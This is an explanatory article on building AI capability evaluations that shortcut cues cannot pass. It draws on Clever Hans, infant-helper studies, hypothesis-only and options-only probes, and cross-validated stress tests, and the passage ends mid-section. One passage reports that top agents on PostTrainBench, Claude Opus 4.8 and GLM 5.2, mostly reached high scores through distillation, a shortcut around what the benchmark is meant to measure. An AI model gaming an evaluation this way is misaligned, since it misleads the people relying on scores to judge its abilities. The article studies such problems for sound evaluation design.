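# Designing Capability Evaluations That Cannot Be Passed by Shortcut Cues

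## Shortcut cues and why correct answers can mislead

A capability evaluation is a set of questions or tasks meant to show that an AI model can perform some operation, such as rotating a shape or reasoning from premises. The result is normally a score, the share of answers the model got right. The score is misleading when some other feature of the questions also identifies the right answers, such as a wrong option that looks out of place or one answer that is correct far more often than the rest. Psychologists' standard example of this problem, the horse Clever Hans, long predates AI models.

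### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, who spent four years teaching him with counting frames and rewards of carrots and bread. By 1904 the horse, answering by tapping a forefoot, appeared to add, multiply, read, spell, work out calendar dates and name musical notes, even for strangers when von Osten was away. Thousands of people watched him, including expert animal trainers, and nobody could find a signal prompting his answers.

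In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the case. They asked the narrow question of whether the questioner was using tricks, and answered no. They also ruled out unintentional signs of any kind then familiar, and recommended a serious investigation. They took no position on whether Hans could think, but Stumpf later complained, in his introduction to Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911; German original 1907), that many people had read the report as saying that Hans could. The commission's own record included a warning from five trials in which von Osten did not know the number that the horse was to work on, and Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of doing the sum. The commission attributed this partly to a misunderstanding over the instructions.

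Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, posed the same kinds of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When Hans read numerals off cards, he was right in 98 percent of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8 percent of 49 trials if nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them with the answers known.

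The horse therefore needed something from the people around him. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and sorted the trials by whether he could see the questioner. Hans answered 89 percent correctly when he could and 6 percent when he could not. An earlier attempt with small blinders had nearly obscured this result, because Hans strained to look past them and in more than a third of the trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Anyone who counted those trials as unseen, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

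The signal was the movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people unknowingly bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then gave a tiny upward jerk when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

Accuracy alone does not reveal the process behind it. In Hans's usual courtyard performances, the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so a horse that could add and a horse that could watch the questioner's head would have given the same answers. No number of further correct answers under those conditions could have shown which kind of horse Hans was. That took trials on which the two explanations predicted different answers. Hans could react in roughly a third of a second to movements that practised observers missed, which was a remarkable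 ability but not the one his audience credited him with.

### The terms

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation. The *intended operation* is the process the evaluation is meant to test. For Hans, "add 3 and 4" was an item and addition was the intended operation. A *shortcut cue* is a feature of an item that helps the solver pick the right answer without performing the intended operation. The questioner's head was a shortcut cue, if we count everything the horse could see as part of the item. Many evaluations of AI models offer a choice of answers that includes *foils*, which are wrong options or non-matching stimuli shown beside the right one. In a test of mental rotation, a foil may be the mirror image of the target shape.

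*Chance level* is the accuracy a solver would reach by guessing. When each of *k* options is equally likely to be correct, it is 1/*k*, or 25 percent for four options. Scoring above chance is weak evidence of ability, because cues can also raise the score. If a cue gives away the answer on a fraction *p* of the items and the solver guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. On a four-option test with a cue on 40 percent of its items, a solver that cannot perform the operation would therefore be expected to score 55 percent. A habitual answer can also be correct by coincidence. Hans tended to tap 3 whatever the question, so Pfungst gave little weight to trials where 3 was correct.

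*Performance* is the observed score, and *competence* is the underlying ability that the score is taken to show. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, complain that most AI studies report performance and assume competence. A score can overstate or understate competence. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, compare Clever Hans, whose high score was misleading, with dogs that failed a standard test of whether they can keep track of a hidden object. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there, but the dogs followed the container. Later studies with other measures suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects, so their low score was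 misleading too.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where a construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed evaluations that many groups use to compare models. It found that 53.4 percent of the articles presenting them offered at least some evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. The accuracy score of one social bias benchmark agreed better with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, so it may measure reasoning rather than bias.

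People most often confuse the last pair of terms. A cue is *exploitable* if the items allow its use, and *exploited* if a given model does use it. Showing that a cue is exploitable does not establish that a model exploits it, as work on natural language inference shows. In that task, a solver decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. It reached 70 percent on a large dataset, even though the question has no proper answer without the premise. A model that saw both sentences reached 91 percent. It is natural to suspect that this model also relied mostly on the hypothesis, but the two scores do not establish that.

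To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a cue-driven model had already solved and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. They made equivalent edits for a related task, for 600 examples in all. The model given the full input chose the new label 75 to 90 percent of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42 percent of the time for the eighth, which changed a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows from the premise. The model therefore mostly used the premise, even though it could have ignored it. This result covers only one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up with more tasks, found that models may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

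### Where cues come from

Some cues are patterns in the test items themselves. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which asks which object in a picture is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them. Question templates, small samples and human filtering can all create such patterns unintentionally, and a solver that learns them can do well without looking at the picture or video.

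Other cues come from what the model already knows. A model that has read about appliances can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without watching the video, because most refrigerators are about the same height. This flaw can be found in a single question, without tallying the answers to many. MMMU is a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions with images. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3 percent of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the images.

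The format of the answer can also carry a cue. Hans tapped out his answers, so a single signal to stop tapping worked for every number. For language models, this kind of cue usually comes from the set of options. In one dataset of written arguments, the word "not" marked the correct line of argument often enough that a model could beat chance by looking for it.

A model may also answer correctly by reciting from memory if the items and their answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers train on text from the open web, so any published benchmark is exposed. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConceptARC at Scale* that nobody can rule out contamination for recent models on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that has been public since 2023.

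A memorised answer belongs on the list because it inflates the score in the same way, but it behaves differently from a cue. The clearest account of the difference comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who sorted the rules a model might follow by how far each one carries. Adapted to evaluations, their scheme looks like this:

| How the model gets its answer | Items it has seen | New items made the same way | New items with the cue removed or reversed |
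|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | right | wrong | wrong |
| Shortcut cue | right | right | wrong |
| Intended operation | right | right | right |

A designer who suspects contamination can write new questions by the same method as the old ones, and a model that had memorized the old questions will score lower. But new questions won't remove a shortcut cue that comes from the method itself. If the answer to half the new counting questions is still "2", guessing "2" works as well as before.

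Real cases may not fit neatly into one row. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, lists "approximate retrieval" separately from both contamination and shortcuts. This is Subbarao Kambhampati's term for a model piecing together an answer from similar questions in its training data. Such a model can correctly answer a reworded item it has never seen and still lack the general ability.

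### Why models find cues and people miss them

Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 paper is still the standard account of why networks trained for a single task, the kind typically studied at the time, take shortcuts. Their simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them and did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. It had learned the shapes' positions, which separated the two groups as well as shape did, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was what mattered.

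Training reinforces any feature that separates the examples. Once a simple predictor works, the most common measure of error puts little pressure on a network to learn another, and the usual optimisation methods also favour simple functions. The network's design matters too, since one built to treat all positions in an image alike could not have taken the stars-and-moons shortcut. More data does not reliably help, because many cues reflect real patterns in the world. Cows do mostly stand on grass, and networks trained on photographs of cows have failed to recognise one on a beach. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia from X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

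Large models today are often tested on a benchmark without having trained on similar questions, so they may not exploit its quirks. Training on such questions can easily remove that protection. Brown and colleagues tested a video model on VSI-Bench with the video withheld, and it scored 25.9. They then trained it on 10,000 questions that used the same templates but covered different scenes, with none taken from the test. The score without video rose to 44.7, and the score with video rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore possible without the video.

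People tend to miss these cues because they would not use them. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by the smell of its paint, although they seemed to be distinguishing subtle colour differences despite their poor colour vision. An experimenter who tells colours apart by sight does not readily think to control for odour. Similarly, when a model answers correctly, we assume that it reached the answer as we would. A person taking a spatial quiz would not tally the answers to thousands of earlier questions to learn that "2" is a likely answer, so we can easily overlook a model's use of this shortcut.

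For that reason, trying a test out on people is poor protection against shortcuts. Beger and colleagues asked people and models to solve ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule they had applied. OpenAI's o3 model, working from a text version of the puzzles, slightly outscored the people. But about 27 percent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, against about 7 percent for the people. The comparison is rough, since the people saw pictures, and about 19 percent of the rules behind the people's correct answers were too unclear to classify. Still, a designer who had checked only the human answers would have thought the puzzles mostly free of shortcuts.

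Looking for cues can also fail if one looks for the wrong ones. Karl Schillings, who exhibited Hans for much of that summer, tried to put the horse off with various movements. When this failed, he decided that visual signs played no part, but he had not tried the right movement. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology, that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This is a sensible default for interpreting a high score, but it helps only once somebody has thought of the shortcut.

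## Stating the operation and listing other ways to the answer

Before drafting any items, a designer can write down the claim that a high score should support, the operation that claim implies, and every other strategy that would give the same answers. Shortcuts are easier to think of when there is a written claim to test them against.

### The claim

If the claim is that a model can work out an order from comparisons between pairs, the intended operation is *transitive inference*, which means concluding that A is bigger than C after reading that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. A vaguer claim, such as "the model can reason", is hard to use because almost any route to the answer could count as reasoning. Evaluators should also state the claim's range, for example any names, any wording of the comparison and lists of up to seven things. If the claim covers unfamiliar names, success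 with familiar animals alone does not support it.

Whether a behaviour counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours, one powerful graphics processor and access to the web to train small language models to score better on a set of tasks. According to *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post on benchmark design, the most promising strategy is distillation, which here means training the small model on reasoning that a stronger model has already written out. The two best agents when the post appeared, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most runs. If the claim is that agents can improve a small model by any available means, they solved the task well. But the benchmark is supposed to track progress towards AI that improves itself, and distillation is a shortcut under that claim because a developer working on the most advanced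 model has no stronger one to copy.

The post also suggests building the list by asking what a model would still be unable to do if it were trained on enough similar items to score 90 percent. Strategies that no current model uses belong on the list too, because once a benchmark becomes popular, people will train models to do well on it.

### The cue-only ceiling

For each cue on the list, the designer can calculate how much it could be worth. Let Y be the right answer to an item and Z the cue. A solver that sees only Z does best by giving, for each value of Z, the answer that is most often right when that value occurs. Its expected accuracy is the *cue-only ceiling*:

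C(Z) = Σ_z P(Z = z) × max_y P(Y = y | Z = z)

The ceiling is computed by finding the probability of the most likely answer at each value of the cue Z, then averaging these probabilities, weighted by how often each value occurs. No solver can do better on those items from Z alone. With *k* options, the ceiling is at least 1/*k*, because the largest of *k* probabilities that add up to one is at least 1/*k*. The test resists Z when the ceiling equals 1/*k*, or chance, which happens only if every answer is equally likely at every value of Z.

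In an invented example, a test has 100 items with two options each, and A and B are each correct on 50 items. The writer tended to spell out the correct answers more fully, so the longer option is right 70 percent of the time. Option A is longer on half the items and B on the other half. Z is the position of the longer option, and the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7.

A solver that always picks the longer option scores 70 percent on this test, getting all 70 of the items where the longer option is correct and none of the other 30. A model with the same score may not have used length, because it could have gotten 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30, which would show no preference for long answers. A model that scores 85 percent must have found some answers another way, but it could have used a second cue.

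Cues can also work together. Suppose the longer option in the invented test is right when the question contains a number, as half of the questions do, and the shorter option is right otherwise. Length alone then yields 50 percent accuracy, as does the presence of a number, but the two together reveal every answer. The designer therefore needs to calculate the ceiling for combinations of cues as well as for each cue. The formula overestimates this ceiling when there are many combinations and few items. If each value of Z occurs on only two items with two options each, the formula gives 75 percent on average even when the answers are random.

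The nearest published standard is in *Competency Problems* (Gardner and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that in a test of language understanding no single feature, such as one word, should carry any information about the right label. This amounts to requiring that no feature alone predict the label better than chance. Eisenstein objected in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) that correlation is a poor guide to which features matter. Using sentences generated by a small random grammar, he showed that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing it would not change the label, and can be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would. Since nearly every feature correlates with the label to some degree, someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat.

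The ceiling has the same limitation. Z can be anything, including the whole item, and the ceiling for the whole item is 100 percent if the items have definite answers. A high ceiling counts against a test only when a solver could use Z without performing the intended operation. For example, the word "excellent" is fair evidence if the claim is that a model can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but it is a shortcut cue if the claim is that the model can follow a reviewer's argument.

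### Helpers and hinderers

Listing a rival strategy is useful only if someone tests it. Psychologists who study infants have a lot of practice with such tests, because infants cannot explain their choices. One dispute among these psychologists has continued since 2007.

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies of 6 and 10 months a puppet show in which a wooden circle with eyes, the "climber", tried and failed to get up a hill. In some scenes a "helper" pushed it to the top, and in others a "hinderer" pushed it down. When the babies were then offered both pushers, most reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) recounts how they had already tested one rival explanation, that babies simply like upward movement.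 They replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself, and babies then chose the upward and downward pushers equally often.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, found another difference in the videos. The climber bounced after reaching the top, so only the helper appeared with an enjoyable bounce. When they made their own version and varied where the climber bounced, the babies' choices changed too, and most picked the hinderer when the climber bounced at the bottom.

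Hamlin replied that the new show differed in the climber's eyes as well as the bounce. The original climber's eyes were fixed so that it looked uphill, but the eyes in the 2012 version were loose and often pointed down, so babies may not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top. Her 2015 paper reports tests of both groups' videos and of new ones that separated the bounce from the gaze.

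| Study | Climber's gaze | Where the climber bounced | Babies choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | loose | top | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | loose | bottom | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | loose | both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, original videos | uphill | top | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, videos from 2012 | loose | top | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, new videos | uphill | nowhere | 19 of 25 |
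| Hamlin, new videos | loose | top | 12 of 25 |

In Hamlin's data, the bounce is neither necessary nor sufficient for babies to choose the helper. But her results conflict with those from 2012 on the same version of the show. In her study 9 of 24 babies picked the helper, compared with 12 of 16 in 2012. She did not rerun the version with the bounce at the bottom, which had been the most damaging to her account. The groups were small, so chance could explain some of the disagreement.

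Larger and later studies cast doubt on whether there was a preference to explain. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories also found no significant preference, which Mitchell calls a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. Whether infants prefer helpers more generally is still an open question. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that babies looked more at the helper in a different scene, where one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. They also cite pooled analyses that still find a preference for helpful characters after including the studies that found none.

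Scarf and colleagues set out to change one cue but may have removed information that the intended operation needed, so a designer of AI evaluations should check that an item is still solvable after removing a cue. Designers should also check that a result is reliable before trying to explain it. The researchers argued for years over the cause of a choice before anyone ran a study large enough to test whether babies reliably made it. This check is easier with a language model, because an evaluator can usually repeat a test hundreds of times in an afternoon.

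### Five principles from animal research

In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators of language models adopt five principles from the study of animal minds.

The first step is to design adversarial controls, with which researchers try to disprove their own explanation. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90 percent of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation, rather than learning to match.

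The next principle is to vary the stimuli. Researchers testing whether macaques could judge the number of shapes on a card had to prevent them from relying on the total dark area. Holding that area constant meant that cards with more shapes had smaller ones, so size became a new cue. They ended up using seven sets of cards, each designed to rule out a different way of succeeding without judging number. The quantity of stimuli also matters. Pigeons given a matching task with 24 pictures memorised the answers, but with up to 768 pictures they learned the rule.

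Rane and colleagues also ask evaluators to study the kinds of mistake a model makes, and to keep claims about its behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it. Biologists use the word "functional" to describe what a behaviour does without making claims about its mechanism. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, which is functional teaching whether or not the adults understand what the pups know. The last principle is to give the subject a fair chance, since failing a task it isn't equipped to attempt, as a fish would fail to ride a bicycle, reveals little about its abilities.

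The review draft of *Position* illustrates the principles with two experiments on transitive inference in GPT-4o. In one, the prompt listed six comparisons that ranked seven items, and the model then had to compare pairs of them. The experimenters varied the items and whether the comparisons used "bigger than" or the sign ">". Accuracy was 97 percent for animals ranked by their real size, 92 percent for random strings of characters and 78 percent for animals in reverse order of size.

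These three figures separate the rival explanations quite well. Knowing the sizes of animals cannot help with random strings, so the model got most of those answers from somewhere else, presumably the comparisons in the prompt. A model that relied entirely on its knowledge of animals would have scored close to zero on the reversed lists. GPT-4o scored well above that but lower than it did on random strings, which suggests that its knowledge interfered with some of the answers.

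The other experiment used a procedure common in animal research. The model saw two neutral words at a time, chose one and was told whether it was correct. Seven words formed a hidden order, and in 60 training trials the model saw only neighbouring pairs, in which A beat B, B beat C and so on. It learned these pairs within three to five trials. On new pairs from the middle of the order, such as B and F, its accuracy was 40 percent, roughly chance.

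Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o lacked a general ability for transitive inference. The drop on reversed lists does show that its performance was fragile, but the result from the word trials is harder to interpret. "B beats C" and "C beats D" don't guarantee that B beats D, as in rock, paper, scissors, so the model may have treated the pairs as six unrelated facts. Telling it that the words formed a line would have been a simple way to check. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, the case is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current models.

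### What Mitchell adds

In a 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Mitchell gave six principles of her own, citing Rane and colleagues among others. Several overlap with theirs: testing alternative strategies, varying the items (as she did with letter-string analogies in altered alphabets), separating performance from competence, and analysing failures.

Her first principle is new and concerns the evaluator. People, including scientists, see human qualities in anything that behaves a little like a person. For example, a monkey that appears to be smiling happily is in fact terrified. This bias helps explain why designers overlook cues they would not use themselves.

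Mitchell goes further than Rane and colleagues, who ask researchers to word their claims about mechanism carefully. She wants researchers to investigate how the model got its answers, for instance by asking it to state the rule it used, as her group did with ConceptARC. She also wants negative results and replications published. AI conference reviewers often dismiss such work as "incremental", which makes a long exchange like the one over helpers and hinderers unlikely.

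### The opposite mistake

A long list of rival strategies can also lead an evaluator to deny abilities that a model has. Geirhos and colleagues recommend against crediting a high-level ability where a shortcut would explain the result, a rule that comes from a principle of animal psychology called Morgan's Canon. Someone ingenious enough can nearly always propose such a shortcut. Hamlin describes critics who reject every generous interpretation of infants' behaviour because they think simpler explanations are always possible and always preferable.

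The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke answered such critics in 1998 with guidelines that Scarf and colleagues tried to follow in their own experiments. The guidelines say that no hypothesis should be presumed false until proven true, and that anyone who attributes an infant's success to sensory or motor processes must provide evidence of those processes. The same standard seems right for models. The claim that a model chose an answer because it was longer needs evidence, just as the claim that it reasoned from the premises does.

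It isn't always clear which explanation is simpler, either. The chimpanzees' 17 rules were less sophisticated than matching, but matching is only one rule. If a sceptic needs a different cue to explain a model's success under each new control, the intended operation starts to look like the simpler explanation.

Failing a control can also mislead if some other demand of the task causes the failure. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Voudouris and colleagues point out that this makes sums with long numbers awkward for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, and that models do much better when researchers reduce the problem. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Hu and Frank of fairly small language models. The probabilities the models assigned to sentences showed a grasp of grammar, but the models did poorly when asked whether sentences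 were grammatical. Before treating a low score as evidence of a missing ability, an evaluator should check that the model can read the format and understands the question.

### A sample table of rival strategies

The table below covers one task. The solver reads six statements, such as "The elephant is bigger than the horse", which together rank seven animals by size, and then says which of two animals is bigger. Rane and colleagues used most of the controls in the table across their experiments. The right answer can still be deduced from the statements under every control, so a model that performs the intended operation should do about as well as it does without them.

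It helps to write down in advance what each rival strategy would score in its control condition. For example, a solver that recalls real sizes should fall to 50 percent on random strings and to nearly zero on a reversed list. Without such predictions, almost any drop in accuracy can seem to confirm the shortcut the designer already suspected.

| Rival strategy | Cue it needs | Control that would expose it |
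|---|---|---|
| Recall how big the animals really are | Real animals in their true order | Use random strings as names, or reverse the order |
| Repeat a comparison from the text | Questions about pairs that the statements compare directly | Ask only about pairs that never appear together |
| Choose the animal that comes up earlier | Statements that run from biggest to smallest | Shuffle the statements |
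| Choose the animal that is never called smaller | The biggest animal appears only as the bigger of a pair, and the smallest only as the smaller | Ask only about animals from the middle of the order |
| Choose the first option in the question | The right answer usually comes first | Ask about every pair in both orders |
| Follow a familiar phrase | "Bigger than" in every statement | Use ">" or an invented word with a stated meaning |

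## Finding cues before release

A table of rival strategies covers only the cues somebody thought of. A *partial-input test* can reveal others. The designer removes information that the intended operation needs from each item, has a model answer what remains, and compares its accuracy with chance. If the model does clearly better than chance, the remaining material contains a cue, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

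### How the test works

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The designer chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a new model on the shortened training items, and measures its accuracy on the shortened test items. A model used this way is called a *probe*. A quicker version prompts an existing model instead of training a new one.

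A task might give six statements that rank seven animals by size, then ask a question such as whether the elephant or the horse is bigger. The designer can delete the statements and give a probe only the question. If the probe still answers 90 percent of these questions correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent, it must be using prior information about the animals' sizes, and the designer needs to replace the animal names.

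Random guessing is not always the right comparison, because a solver that always gives the most common answer can do better. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a probe that scored 85.3 percent on a two-label dataset. The probe chose the same label every time, and 85.3 percent of the test items had that label, so the high score is not evidence that the probe found a cue.

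Training a probe also avoids a limitation of the cue-only ceiling, which is near 100 percent for almost any test when the cue is the entire remaining text. A probe has to apply what it learned from some items to unseen ones, so its accuracy reflects recurring patterns. Apart from sampling error, that accuracy cannot exceed the true ceiling, but it can be much lower.

### Hypothesis-only tests

In natural language inference, the obvious part to remove is the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) removed the premises from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. To build SNLI, its makers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

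The probe was a simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Without the captions, it labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test sentences correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

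To find out which words gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the *pointwise mutual information* between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. "Nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction; "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" with a hypothesis that follows from the premise; and words such as "tall", "sad" and "because" with a neutral hypothesis.

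Most of these cues seem to come from people writing quickly. Negation is an easy way to contradict a caption, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have contributed too, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of a true hypothesis. Length was another cue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. Even the most predictive words were not very frequent, so a designer who looked for a single such word would have underestimated the problem.

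Poliak and colleagues, working in parallel, gave a neural network only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them. Four of the ten show how differently such results can read:

| Dataset | What the pairs are about | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best published system using both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
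| SPR | Properties of people and things in an event, such as awareness | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| ADD-1 | Adding or removing an adjective | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| DPR | What a pronoun refers to | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

On SPR, the probe outscored every published system that read both sentences, so none of those scores was evidence that a system had used the premise. On DPR, the probe did no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence that the dataset has no cues. Systems that read both sentences also did no better than guessing, so the models of the time may have been unable to learn anything from the dataset, including any cues it has.

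Poliak and colleagues add that a hypothesis-only probe may succeed legitimately. Common knowledge about the world makes some hypotheses plausible or implausible, and using it may be a fair part of understanding language. They worry more about statistical quirks of the dataset. A high hypothesis-only score doesn't show which of the two the probe relied on, so someone has to read the items it got right.

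Gururangan and colleagues also used the probe to sort the test items into "easy" ones, which it labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it did not. The best of three full-input systems scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues. The figures don't establish this, because items without a giveaway word may be harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger later edited the premises and found that a model can mostly use the premise even when it could have ignored it.

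*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines tests where a model judges what went wrong in an AI agent's run, notes that accuracy on the hard items counts only the model's gains over the probe. A more complete comparison also counts losses, which are items that the probe got right and the model got wrong. The difference between the model's and the probe's overall scores equals gains minus losses. For the best system on SNLI, gains come to about 24 percent of all items and losses to about 4 percent. We would expect few losses from a model that follows the cues, but also from a good reader who finds those items easy.

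Replacing the human writers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained probes on three datasets written by language models, and these probes could also label many hypotheses without the premise. Probes trained on one model's writing did much better on the other models' writing than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing contains some of the same cues.

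### Options-only and blind tests

The designer of a multiple-choice test can look for cues by hiding the questions and showing a model only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's own training questions if there were any. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half.

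The last column of the table below puts their results on a common scale by listing *p*, the share of items that the options give away. These values come from the earlier formula, accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, which assumes that the solver guesses whenever the cue fails.

| Benchmark | Options-only accuracy | Chance | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% | 19% |
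| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. Random guessing therefore scores lower, but a larger share of the questions can be answered from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell from right answers. The probe scored 61 percent on an imitation of MMLU in which a model had written the questions and all the options.

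Their results also show how much training matters. One model from the same experiment scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when they prompted it with the options without training it, and 41 percent after training. The difference is even clearer on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, which is a benchmark about how a passage continues. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained probe did better, scoring 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag.

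Having a model reason for longer does not replace training it to find cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models given only the answer options beat chance whether or not they reasoned first, and that much longer reasoning did not help significantly.

Models can sometimes answer a sound item from the options alone, because an option may be a false statement that a knowledgeable solver can rule out without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, therefore examines how models reach their answers without the question. It flags an item as containing a shortcut by a majority vote of three models, since a single model's verdicts are noisier. When models received the whole item, they did much better on questions they could also answer from the options alone. They did slightly worse on the flagged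 items than on the rest.

In a *blind test*, the designer withholds the picture or video. GPT-4o scored 52.3 percent on MMMU's multiple-choice questions in such a test. Brown and colleagues report that LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, scored 49.4 percent on 900 MMMU questions with the images and 42.8 percent without them. Most of its score on this test of visual understanding therefore did not depend on the images.

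A blind test can also miss shortcut cues if the model has not been trained on similar questions. The video model that Brown and colleagues tested on VSI-Bench scored 25.9 without the video, below the 34.0 that a solver would get by always giving the most frequent answer. Larger language models did hardly any better without the video, so by this test VSI-Bench looked sound. But the benchmark already contained patterns that the video model learned later, when it was trained on similar questions.

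### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training the probe on the test itself. A separate set of training questions might not share quirks that arose when somebody drew, filtered or wrote this particular set. Their method, the *Test-set Stress-Test*, uses a standard technique called *k-fold cross-validation*:

1. Remove the images or videos and keep the text of each question and its options.
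2. Divide the questions into *k* groups, called folds, usually five.
3. Train a text-only language model on four folds, including the right answers, and have it answer the questions in the fifth.
4. Repeat this with each fold left out in turn, starting from the original model every time.
5. Calculate the accuracy over all the questions and compare it with the accuracy of the same language model before training.

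Every question thus gets an answer from a model that never trained on it. Memorising the training questions would not help, so any improvement must come from something the questions have in common.

The method also gives each question *x* a *bias score*:

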